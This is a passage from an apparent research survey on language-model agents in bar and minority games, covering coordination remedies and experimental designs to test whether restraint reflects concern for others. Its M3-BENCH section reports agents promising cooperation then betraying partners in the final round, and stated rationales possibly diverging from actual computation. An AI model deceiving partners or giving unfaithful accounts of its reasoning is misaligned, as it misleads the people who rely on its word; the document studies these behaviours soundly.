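An explicit rule for using the numbers helped some models that had not used them unprompted. When the prompt told agents with a number below 0.22 to use the smaller server and left the others free to choose, Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 completed jobs. Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the agents free to choose also picked the smaller server. When the rule assigned a server to every agent, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs, but Luna did no better than with the partial rule.

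Even when every agent obeyed perfectly, some capacity went unused because the number of agents with private numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group. Private numbers can help a group do as well as independent choice allows. To do better reliably, the group needs coordinated roles, numbers handed out so that the right share always falls below the cut-off, or another round in which agents can react to the result.

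### When agents share an identifier

An experimenter can also accidentally correlate agents' choices through prompt details that have nothing to do with the game. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of four agents decided once, without communicating, whether to take part in an unspecified activity. Each group's goal was for a third of its members to take part, and its loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that did.

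With four agents, the lowest possible loss is 0.007, when exactly one takes part. If each takes part independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056. The table compares these values with the results for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both with reasoning turned on.

| Pattern of play or information in the prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|
| *Exactly one agent takes part* | 0.007 |
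| A different random identifier or number for each agent | 0.041 to 0.051 |
| *Each agent takes part with probability 1/3* | 0.056 |
| *Nobody takes part* | 0.111 |
| One random identifier for the whole group | 0.21 (Sol), 0.19 (Gemini) |
| Different identifiers created at the same moment | 0.385 (Sol), 0.368 (Gemini) |

The identifiers were 32-character codes like those software uses to label records. Both models tended to read the code as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked about as well as tossing a weighted coin when the identifiers were private, but when all four agents shared one, they usually reached the same answer. Sol's groups were unanimous in 91 percent of cases and Gemini's in 88 percent, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected if agents had chosen independently at the same rates. The average rate of taking part stayed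 about the same, so the problem would not have shown up in that average.

Giving agents different identifiers is not always enough. Some common identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so those created together start with the same digits. These identifiers all fell far below a third of the range, and more than 90 percent of agents took part. Simple labels from 1 to 4 did make Sol's agents choose differently, but the agents took part too often on average. Those labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4 took part in 92, 2, 100 and 34 percent of groups, an average of 57 percent instead of 33.

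Telling agents to choose at random helped only partly. When they were told to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the other agents, groups with a shared identifier still chose unanimously in 61 percent of cases for Sol and 69 percent for Gemini. With the same instruction but no identifier, Sol's agents took part in 3 percent of cases and Gemini's in none.

When each agent saw both a private identifier and a shared one, it relied mainly on the private one, and the loss stayed close to the loss with private identifiers alone. Anyone running a bar game with reasoning models should therefore check the full prompts for names, timestamps, record numbers and random seeds, and note which ones the agents share.

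### Telling agents that they face copies

An agent that knows the others are copies might realise that it needs a way to differ from them. It might also conclude that they will all reason alike and settle on the obvious choice. In about 53,000 single-round games, Sinishaw and colleagues told every agent that the others ran the same model.

Choosing differently was the hardest task for the downloadable models. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models that did badly when players had to differ, did well in games that reward making the same choice. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that knowing they are playing with copies of themselves helps agents make the same choice and can hinder them when they need to differ. But they did not run the games without this information, so the models might have made the same choices without it.

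*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Hayler and colleagues in which agents also knew that their partner was an identical copy, but they developed no convention for dividing the work.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward choosing differently, which is hard to explain if the prompts were identical. If every pair of different actions has the same payoff, two copies with identical choice probabilities can do no better than the symmetric mixed equilibrium, which scores 0. Something must have distinguished the players. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, so these labels or each side's view of the payoffs may have given them roles. However, Sinishaw and colleagues also write that agents had no player index to break the tie.

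Larger teams and more options made the task harder. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B beat the equilibrium in team congestion games with two actions but fell slightly below it with three.

A direct test would add a sentence to the prompt in half of the groups saying that the other agents run the same model, and an equally long but irrelevant sentence in the remaining groups. The rest of the prompt, including any player numbers, would have to stay the same.

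### Deriving roles from the scene

Yuan and colleagues propose that agents work out a division of labour from the situation they all see. Their method, Theory of Scene, adds two questions to the prompt. The agent first decides whether the work is already divided, then whether each target needs several agents at once, needs only one, or has to wait for an earlier step. It uses these answers to plan for the whole team and carries out the part that belongs to its public role, such as Leader or Follower.

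In the main test, two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets. If both chose the same target in a step, neither got it. Agents with identical choice probabilities choose different targets in the first step with a probability of at most 7/8. Even if they choose as well as possible, the chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27.

With the new method, agents running Qwen3.5-35B collected everything within ten steps in 99.3 percent of 150 games. Agents that tried to predict their partner's choice and respond to it succeeded in 72.7 percent, and agents that only reasoned about the scene succeeded in 40.7 percent. Prediction helped even though, after the first step, agents correctly predicted their partner's target only about 30 percent of the time. A wrong prediction does no harm as long as the two agents choose different targets.

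The method depends on the roles being different. The next table shows its success rate when Yuan and colleagues varied only the labels and the temperature.

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same description for both agents | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Labels alone were not enough either. Without the added questions, agents called Leader and Follower completed no games at temperature 0, because the labels did not specify which targets belonged to which agent.

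Agents face a difficulty similar to the bar game's in one of the tests by Yuan and colleagues, who did not test a bar game itself. The agents harvest whole units from a shared pool that regrows. With 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit each, so the pool survives only if 50 agents take one unit and 50 take nothing. Agents using the method usually divide the harvest equally, but that does not determine which 50 should take nothing. In smaller groups, some pools collapsed when the agents divided the whole pool in one round instead of the half that would regrow.

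In a bar with ten agents and six places, agents labelled A0 to A9 could derive the rule that the first six go. That would fill the bar exactly, but the same four agents would stay home every week.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips of the final choice | A program that reverses choices at a rate suited to the capacity | It also reverses choices that were right |
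| Higher temperature | Choice probabilities that are not already close to 0 or 1 | Nearly unanimous agents stay nearly unanimous |
| Private numbers | A different number for each agent, and a model that uses it or follows a rule for it | Some models ignore the number or refuse to answer, and attendance still varies by chance |
| Fixed roles | A distinct label for each agent and a common rule for using it | The same agents always miss out, and the rule has to change with capacity |
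| Different models | Models that choose differently in this particular game | Different models often make the same choice |
| Taking turns | Agent numbers, the round number and a common rule | A mistake or a missing agent leaves a place empty or overfills the bar |

No study found so far tests random flips as a remedy for language-model agents, but their effect can be calculated for the nine-agent server game. If all nine agents request the larger server and the program switches each request with a probability of 15 percent, the average rises from 6 to 7.13 jobs. The same flips lower the average from 8 to 7.60 if the agents have already divided correctly, with seven choosing the larger server and two the smaller.

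Temperature is a weak remedy for similar reasons. Suppose a model answers without reasoning and favours one choice by 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the odds to about 10 to 1, so 91 percent of agents still make the same choice. The identical Qwen agents in the labels table are an example of how little temperature can achieve.

Random numbers work better if every agent can see everyone's number. Agents can then rank themselves, and if those with the six lowest numbers go, they exactly fill a six-place bar. Drawing new numbers each round gives every agent an equal chance of going. Patil and colleagues used such a ranking to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a game where two players must choose different actions, their agents always succeeded, while agents without the ranking succeeded about half the time.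 In another test, agents given unstructured noise instead of the ranking had a win rate of zero. None of these agents were language models, and a language model might misread a list of ten numbers.

Mixing models works only if their habits complement one another. Four of the five models in the server test made nearly the same choice, so a group drawn from those four would have crowded the larger server too. By contrast, seven Haiku agents and two Gemini agents would complete about 7.4 jobs if they behaved as they did in single-model groups, but an experimenter would have to test both models first to know this. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer in 91 to 95 percent of cases when they received the same identifiers, compared with 53 percent expected by chance. That experiment did not include mixed groups.

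Yuan and colleagues tested mixed pairs. With simple reasoning about the scene, a Qwen3.5-35B agent paired with a Gemma-4-26B agent succeeded in 53.3 percent of games, compared with 40.7 percent for two Qwen agents and 48.7 percent for two Gemma agents. The advantage over the Gemma pair is small enough that it could be due to chance. In Johnson's experiment with small models, diversity appeared to help only when places were plentiful.

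Taking turns is the only remedy in the table that can fill every place in every round and also share the places equally. For example, with ten agents numbered 0 to 9 and six places, agent i could go in round t if the last digit of i + 6t is below 6. Exactly six agents then go each round, and each agent goes in three rounds out of five. Agents could also choose one after another and see the earlier choices, but Patil and colleagues point out that this takes as many steps as there are agents and requires an agreed order. The program running the experiment can supply that order, but the agents then no longer choose simultaneously.

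If the prompt contains the whole rule, high efficiency shows that agents can follow instructions, not that they can organise themselves. An experimenter can separate the two by running three conditions with the same payoffs: all agents have the same label, each has a different label, or each has a different label and a rule for using it. If agents do better in the second condition than in the first, they have found a use for the labels on their own. The difference between the second and third conditions shows how much more they gain from being given the rule.

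## Testing whether restraint is concern for others

Restraint counts as concern for others only if an agent gives up some of its own payoff to protect theirs. Before claiming that an agent is concerned for others, an experimenter has to rule out several other reasons for staying home, most of which have nothing to do with the other players.

### Reasons for staying home

The table lists the main explanations and what each predicts when the experimenter changes one thing at a time.

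| Reason for staying home | Only the harm to other players grows | The agent knows exactly how many others will go | The wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Stays more often | Stays if its visit would hurt others enough | Little change |
| Expecting a crowd | No change | Takes the option that pays it more | Little change |
| Risk aversion | No change | Takes the option that pays it more | Little change |
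| A cautious persona | No change | May still stay | Goes more often without the persona |
| A stated group goal | Stays more often | Stays if its visit would hurt the group | Goes more often without the goal |
| Extrapolating from recent attendance | No change | Goes if it uses the stated number instead of the record | Changes if the record is shorter or in another order |
| An association with the venue | No change | May still stay | Changes with the venue's name |
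| Invalid replies counted as staying | No change, unless the new text causes more invalid replies | Same | Changes with the reply format or length limit |

Earlier experiments contain examples of several of these. Mori and Johnson's risk-averse persona kept overload low, and the warned drivers avoided the faster road because they expected a crowd there. Johnson's digit-predicting models were given no indication that other players had payoffs, yet the agents using them often stayed away after high attendance.

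Following a stated group goal is the explanation for restraint that is hardest to distinguish from concern for others, because an agent that follows an instruction to protect the group will also respond to the other agents' payoffs. The only way to separate the two explanations is to remove the instruction.

The table lists the same predictions for an agent that expects a crowd and one that dislikes risk, but a lottery can distinguish them. Suppose an uncrowded visit earns 10 points, a crowded visit 0 and staying home 5, and an agent stays home even though the bar has a 60 percent chance of being uncrowded. The experimenter can then offer the same agent a choice between 5 certain points and a ticket that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points and is otherwise worth 0. If the agent refuses the ticket too, it dislikes risk. If it takes the ticket, it probably expected a bigger crowd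 than the odds implied, or had some other reason to avoid the bar.

The column on harm to others assumes that the agent doesn't expect the other players to react. In an ordinary bar game, a selfish agent might reason that larger losses will keep the others away, and then go more often itself. The cleanest tests therefore hold the other players' behavior fixed.

### What concern would do to attendance

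Attendance alone can't reveal concern, as a calculation for GAMA-Bench's game shows. It has ten agents, six places and the same payoffs as the bar in the lottery example. Let w be how much an agent values a point for another player relative to a point for itself. If F is the chance that at most five of the other nine go, and r is the chance that exactly six go, the agent is indifferent when

10F − 5 = 60w × r.

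The left side is what the agent expects to gain by going. The right side is the expected harm to six visitors who would each lose 10 points, multiplied by how much the agent cares about them. If every agent uses the same probability of going, the equation gives the following results.

| Agents | Probability of going | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (w = 0) | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| Value another's point at a quarter of their own (w = 0.25) | 0.50 | 5.0 |
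| Value everyone's points equally (w = 1) | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Selfish and risk-averse | 0.52 | 5.2 |

The risk-averse agents in the last row value a payoff at its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk. They need a 71 percent chance of an uncrowded bar before they go, while a selfish, risk-neutral agent needs 50 percent. The risk-averse agents go exactly as often as risk-neutral agents that value another player's point at 0.19 of their own. Since both groups choose independently with the same probability, a researcher can't tell them apart by any measure of attendance.

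By the same calculation, agents that cared about everyone equally would still fill about four places on average, or all six if they could agree on a rota. Concern for others therefore doesn't explain attendance far below four, such as GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Fair shares in simulated bars

Chen and Gostoli (2015), in *Coordination in the El Farol Bar problem*, simulated players with what they call social preferences to find out whether the bar could be full every week while everyone visited equally often. The bar had 60 places for 100 players, and each player could see the choices, strategies and results of four neighbours. The players stood either in a ring or on a grid whose opposite edges joined.

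Each player had a table with 16 rows, one for every combination of the four neighbours' last choices, and each row gave the player's next move. A player counted a decision as right if they went and found room, or stayed home when the bar was full. After at least ten rounds with a table, a player who had made mistakes copied a neighbour with a better record. If no neighbour qualified, the player occasionally changed one row at random.

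With this learning rule alone, attendance settled at exactly 60 in all 1,000 runs on each network, typically after about 5,000 rounds. In the most common outcome, the same 60 players always went and the other 40 never did. All players went equally often in 18 percent of runs on the grid and 2 percent on the ring.

Chen and Gostoli then gave some or all players on the grid a minimum number of visits. A player who fell short kept looking for a new strategy even if all their decisions had been right. When everyone wanted to go at least 10 percent of the time, about 40 percent of runs ended in equal shares. When everyone wanted to go at least 60 percent of the time, every run ended that way.

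A minority of players who cared about fairness could produce equal shares. If 10 of the 100 players insisted on going 60 percent of the time and the rest had no minimum, equal shares became the most common outcome. With 20 such players, every run ended that way. Players who wanted to go at least as often as their neighbours did on average had a similar effect, though it took about 25 of them to guarantee equal shares.

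In one of these equal outcomes, every player copied what the neighbour to the west had done in the previous round. The pattern of visitors and absentees then moved one step east each round. Every player went to the bar in six rounds out of ten, and exactly 60 players were there each round.

This is a demand for one's own fair share, which differs from concern for others. A player who went every week and always found room was satisfied, even if a neighbour never got in. No player gave up a visit to spare someone else. The pressure for equality came from players who were missing out.

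When a group of language-model agents moves from unequal to equal shares, an experimenter can check the records to see which agents changed their behavior first. If agents that rarely got in started going more often and pushed the others out, they were claiming a share. If frequent visitors started staying home while they could still expect a place, concern for others is more plausible. Total attendance doesn't distinguish these cases, because Chen and Gostoli's bar filled exactly with or without the preference.

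The result also depends on group size. With 225 players, no run ended in equal shares, even when as many as 40 of them wanted a fair share. Chen and Gostoli conclude that social preferences no longer guarantee equality in large groups. But 40 players were only 18 percent of the group, slightly less than the proportion that guaranteed equality among 100 players, so a higher proportion might still work.

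### Agent 18

The most striking example of apparent concern for others comes from Takata and colleagues' bar on a grid. The 20 identical agents started without memories. In one run, Agent 18 left as the bar became crowded and wrote, "I will move to (6, 0) to create more space". It said it would keep contributing to the positive atmosphere and encouraged the others to keep spreading "good vibes". The bar was ten cells wide and centred on (0, 0), so the agent was moving just outside it.

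Takata and colleagues describe Agent 18 as consistently altruistic and most of the others as pursuing their own enjoyment. They regard its altruism as a social role that emerged from the agents' interactions, since the program didn't assign it. Agent 18 left, which freed a place, and the reason it gave referred to other visitors, whom a purely selfish agent would have had no need to mention.

The prompt specified no payoffs, so Agent 18 gave up nothing measurable by leaving. Leaving also got it out of an uncomfortable bar, and a selfish agent that disliked crowds would have done the same. The move was not unusual, because agents moved more often when the bar was crowded, mostly towards the exit.

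The agents' friendly tone is little evidence of concern for others, because they used it both when they stayed and added to the crowding and when they left and relieved it. On their way to the bar they invited others to join them, and outside it they said they looked forward to making friends. One agent still in the crowded bar wrote, "Let's keep the positive energy flowing despite the crowd!"

Agent 18 is also a single example that the researchers picked from one run. They report no count of similar exits across their ten runs. If agents mentioned making space in 5 percent of exits, whatever their reason for leaving, a run with 50 exits would have a 92 percent chance of containing at least one such message.

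Agent 18's consistency is better evidence than a single message, but the notes it carried from one step to the next could explain that consistency. Once the agent had noted that it was making room for others, the note could have prompted it to do so again. The agent would then have kept acting out a role that could have started with one chance choice of words.

Takata and colleagues could test this by restarting the run from just before Agent 18 left. In some restarts, they would add to the prompt that the agent was comfortable but the other visitors found the bar crowded. If the agent still left, its own discomfort could not be the reason. In other restarts, they would replace its memory with that of another agent in the bar. If Agent 18 then stayed, its departure in the original run depended on what it had written earlier.

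### What stated reasons can show

Agent 18 wrote its message after choosing its move, so the message has the same weakness as the rationales in Ilami and Heydari's experiment. Having the agent give its reasons first would remove this problem, but those reasons might still not be the ones that determine its choice.

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from agents' stated reasons by comparing them with the agents' actions and messages. Their benchmark has 24 games, including a minority game with five players and 30 rounds. The agents know how many rounds there are and see every player's past choices. In one version they can also send a message before each round.

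The benchmark gives each agent three scores:

- The behaviour score is the average of four equally weighted measures, which are how often the agent wins, how rarely it changes sides, how accurately it predicts the others and how much it earns.
- The reasoning score is based on the short explanation that follows each choice. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the explanation for signs of cooperative intent, self-interest, deception and other qualities.
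- The communication score covers messages. The same model assigns each message to one of 15 categories, such as a promise, a threat or small talk, and rates how well it matches the agent's action.

Xie and colleagues also calculate how much the three scores differ. A large gap could indicate that an agent promises one thing and does another. In one example from a different game, an agent promised in round 9 to cooperate to the end, then betrayed its partner in round 10.

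The behaviour score has a weakness in the minority game because the benchmark rewards stability even when it doesn't help an agent win. Against four players who toss fair coins, an agent wins 31 percent of rounds whether it also tosses a coin or always picks the same side, but it scores 12.5 points more out of 100 if it never changes sides. Players who take turns on the winning side also lose points for switching, although taking turns is the fairest way to share the wins.

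The main results table gives scores for three other group games and an average for all six, so it doesn't show how any model did in the minority game. Across the six games, GPT-5 pro averaged 88.2 for behaviour, 92.2 for reasoning and 77.2 for communication, while the 50 human participants averaged 82.8, 80.2 and 85.3. Xie and colleagues find the same pattern in other reasoning models, which explain their choices well but communicate less effectively. These averages combine too many different measures to show whether an agent cared about the others.

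The agents' instructions are a more serious problem for testing whether they care about others. Each agent must maximise its own total payoff and explain why its choice does so. An agent that cared about the others would therefore have to disobey its instructions to say so, while one without that concern has no reason to hide its self-interest.

Even so, the comparison can show that a record of cooperation is misleading. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round game in which two players could each cooperate or betray the other. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, cooperated for nine rounds and betrayed its partner in the last. Its explanations were rated 34 out of 100 for self-interest in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Both players knew when the game would end, so even a selfish player had a reason to cooperate early on to keep its partner's goodwill.

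Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the reasoning an agent states, which may differ from the computation that produced its choice. Three human experts rated 200 episodes and largely agreed with the judge model. This shows that people and the judge read the explanations similarly, but it does not show that the explanations are true.

Another game in the benchmark, a public goods game, offers better evidence. Five players each have 10 points per round and can put some into a common pot, which grows by 60 percent before the players share it equally. For each point an agent contributes, it loses 0.68 points and the other four gain 1.28 points between them. Nobody can repay a contribution made in the last of the ten rounds, so an agent that understands the game and still contributes then is giving up points, against its instructions.

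Group results are also a poor guide to motives. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment using language-model agents. Players on a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Of nine models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, and cooperation among its agents declined early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

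Within these totals, individual agents behaved differently from individual people. On a regular grid, cooperation rates varied more between people than between agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. The agents also responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had done. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, and so had no concern for others, the group's cooperation over time followed the human pattern more closely on both fixed networks.

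### A test with a certain outcome

The bar and minority game experiments described so far did not change the other players' payoffs while keeping the agent's own payoffs fixed. The following design does, but it is an illustration with invented numbers, not a completed experiment.

The bar has six places, and the agent knows that six other players are certain to attend. It makes a single choice. Going pays it 2 points and staying home pays 1. Unlike in the ordinary bar game, the agent gains from going even though it overfills the bar. There are two versions:

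- In the harm version, each of the six others earns 10 points if the agent stays home and 2 if it goes. A visit therefore costs them 48 points in total.
- In the fixed version, each of the others earns 10 points whatever the agent does.

The agent faces no risk and has no attendance to predict, and a selfish agent should go in both versions. The difference between the two rates of staying home measures how strongly the agents respond to harm to others. For example, if 90 percent stay home in the harm version and 15 percent in the fixed version, the difference is 75 percentage points. With 200 independent replies per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. The same number of replies gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 20 percent.

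The fixed version also shows whether the agents pursue points at all. A language model has no reason to pursue them unless something in its prompt or training leads it to. If half the agents stay home in the fixed version, points have little influence on their choices, so staying home in the harm version is not much of a sacrifice. Telling agents to maximise their own points solves this problem, but the experiment then tests whether they disobey. It is worth running the experiment with and without that instruction.

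The game should last one round, and the prompt should state that the agent will never meet the others again. Otherwise, a selfish agent might stay home hoping for a favour later.

A preference for equality could also affect the result. In the harm version, a visit leaves everyone with 2 points, while staying home leaves the agent with 1 and the others with 10 each. An agent that mainly wants equal outcomes would go, and the experimenter could mistake it for a selfish one. In a second pair of versions, the others could start with 0 points and lose 8 each if the agent goes, so equality would favour staying home. An agent that stays home in both harm versions is responding to the others' loss rather than to inequality.

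### Measuring how much an agent cares

In the basic test, an agent that stays home gives up 1 point to save the others 48, so even slight concern for them is enough to keep it home. Raising the payoff for going shows how strong that concern is.

| Payoff for going | What the agent gives up by staying home | The agent stays if it values another's point at more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 of its own |
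| 13 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 24 | 0.50 |
| 49 | 48 | 1.00 |

These values can predict attendance in the repeated game. If the agents stay home when going pays 2 but go when it pays 13, they value another player's point at between 0.02 and 0.25 of their own. Assuming they are otherwise selfish and don't mind risk, the earlier equation predicts average attendance between 5.0 and 5.9 in GAMA-Bench's game. If only three agents attend on average, something besides this degree of concern is keeping the rest at home.

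### Controls for wording and obliging behaviour

Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and a model may have learned that the agreeable answer is to give way. Such an agent could stay home because the prompt resembles a situation where a polite person would step aside, without weighing how much anyone gains or loses. In the basic test, this habit can look the same as concern for others, but four versions of the test together can distinguish the two.

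| Effect of going | Selfish agent | Agent that values everyone's points equally | Agent that always gives way | Agent that avoids any mention of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains 1, others lose 8 each | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Agent gains 1, others unaffected | Goes | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Agent gains 1, others lose 0.01 each | Goes | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Agent loses 1, others gain 8 each | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |

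The last row is especially useful because the considerate choice is to go. An agent that stays home in both the first and last rows is probably deferring to others out of habit. Another version could state that the six visitors have asked the agent to join them, even though its arrival would lower each of their payoffs by 8 points. An agent that wants to oblige would go, while one that cares about their payoffs would stay home.

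Comparing models before and after changes to their training could also help. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that modified versions of Llama 3.1 cooperated at systematically different rates from the originals, which is a reason to test several versions of a model before attributing its restraint to a general concern for others.

If an agent responds correctly to the size of the gains and losses in every version, its choices alone can't show whether it cares about others or has learned a rule to protect other people's payoffs. Both count as concern under the definition used here, because the agent gives up points to prevent a loss to others. The result would therefore not show that the model feels anything for them.

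The experimenter should also use several wordings of each version, swap the order of the options and describe the venue as a bar, a library or a room. The venue's name matters because Takata and colleagues' agents behaved differently when a library replaced the bar. Running each version with no persona, a cautious one and a selfish one would show whether the response to harm depends on the persona. Two payoff versions, three venues, three personas and four wordings make 72 combinations, so 20 short replies to each would total 1,440.

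If a persona or venue influences agents' tendency to stay home equally in both payoff versions, it doesn't affect the difference between the two stay-home rates unless it pushes both close to 0 or 100 percent. For example, if cautious agents always stay home, the difference is zero however much they care about others.

The experimenter should count refusals separately from decisions to stay home. A model may refuse more often when the prompt mentions harming others, and counting those refusals as staying home would make the model look concerned for others. The experimenter should also ask a separate copy of the model what each player would earn under either choice. If the copy answers incorrectly, the agent may have stayed home by mistake.
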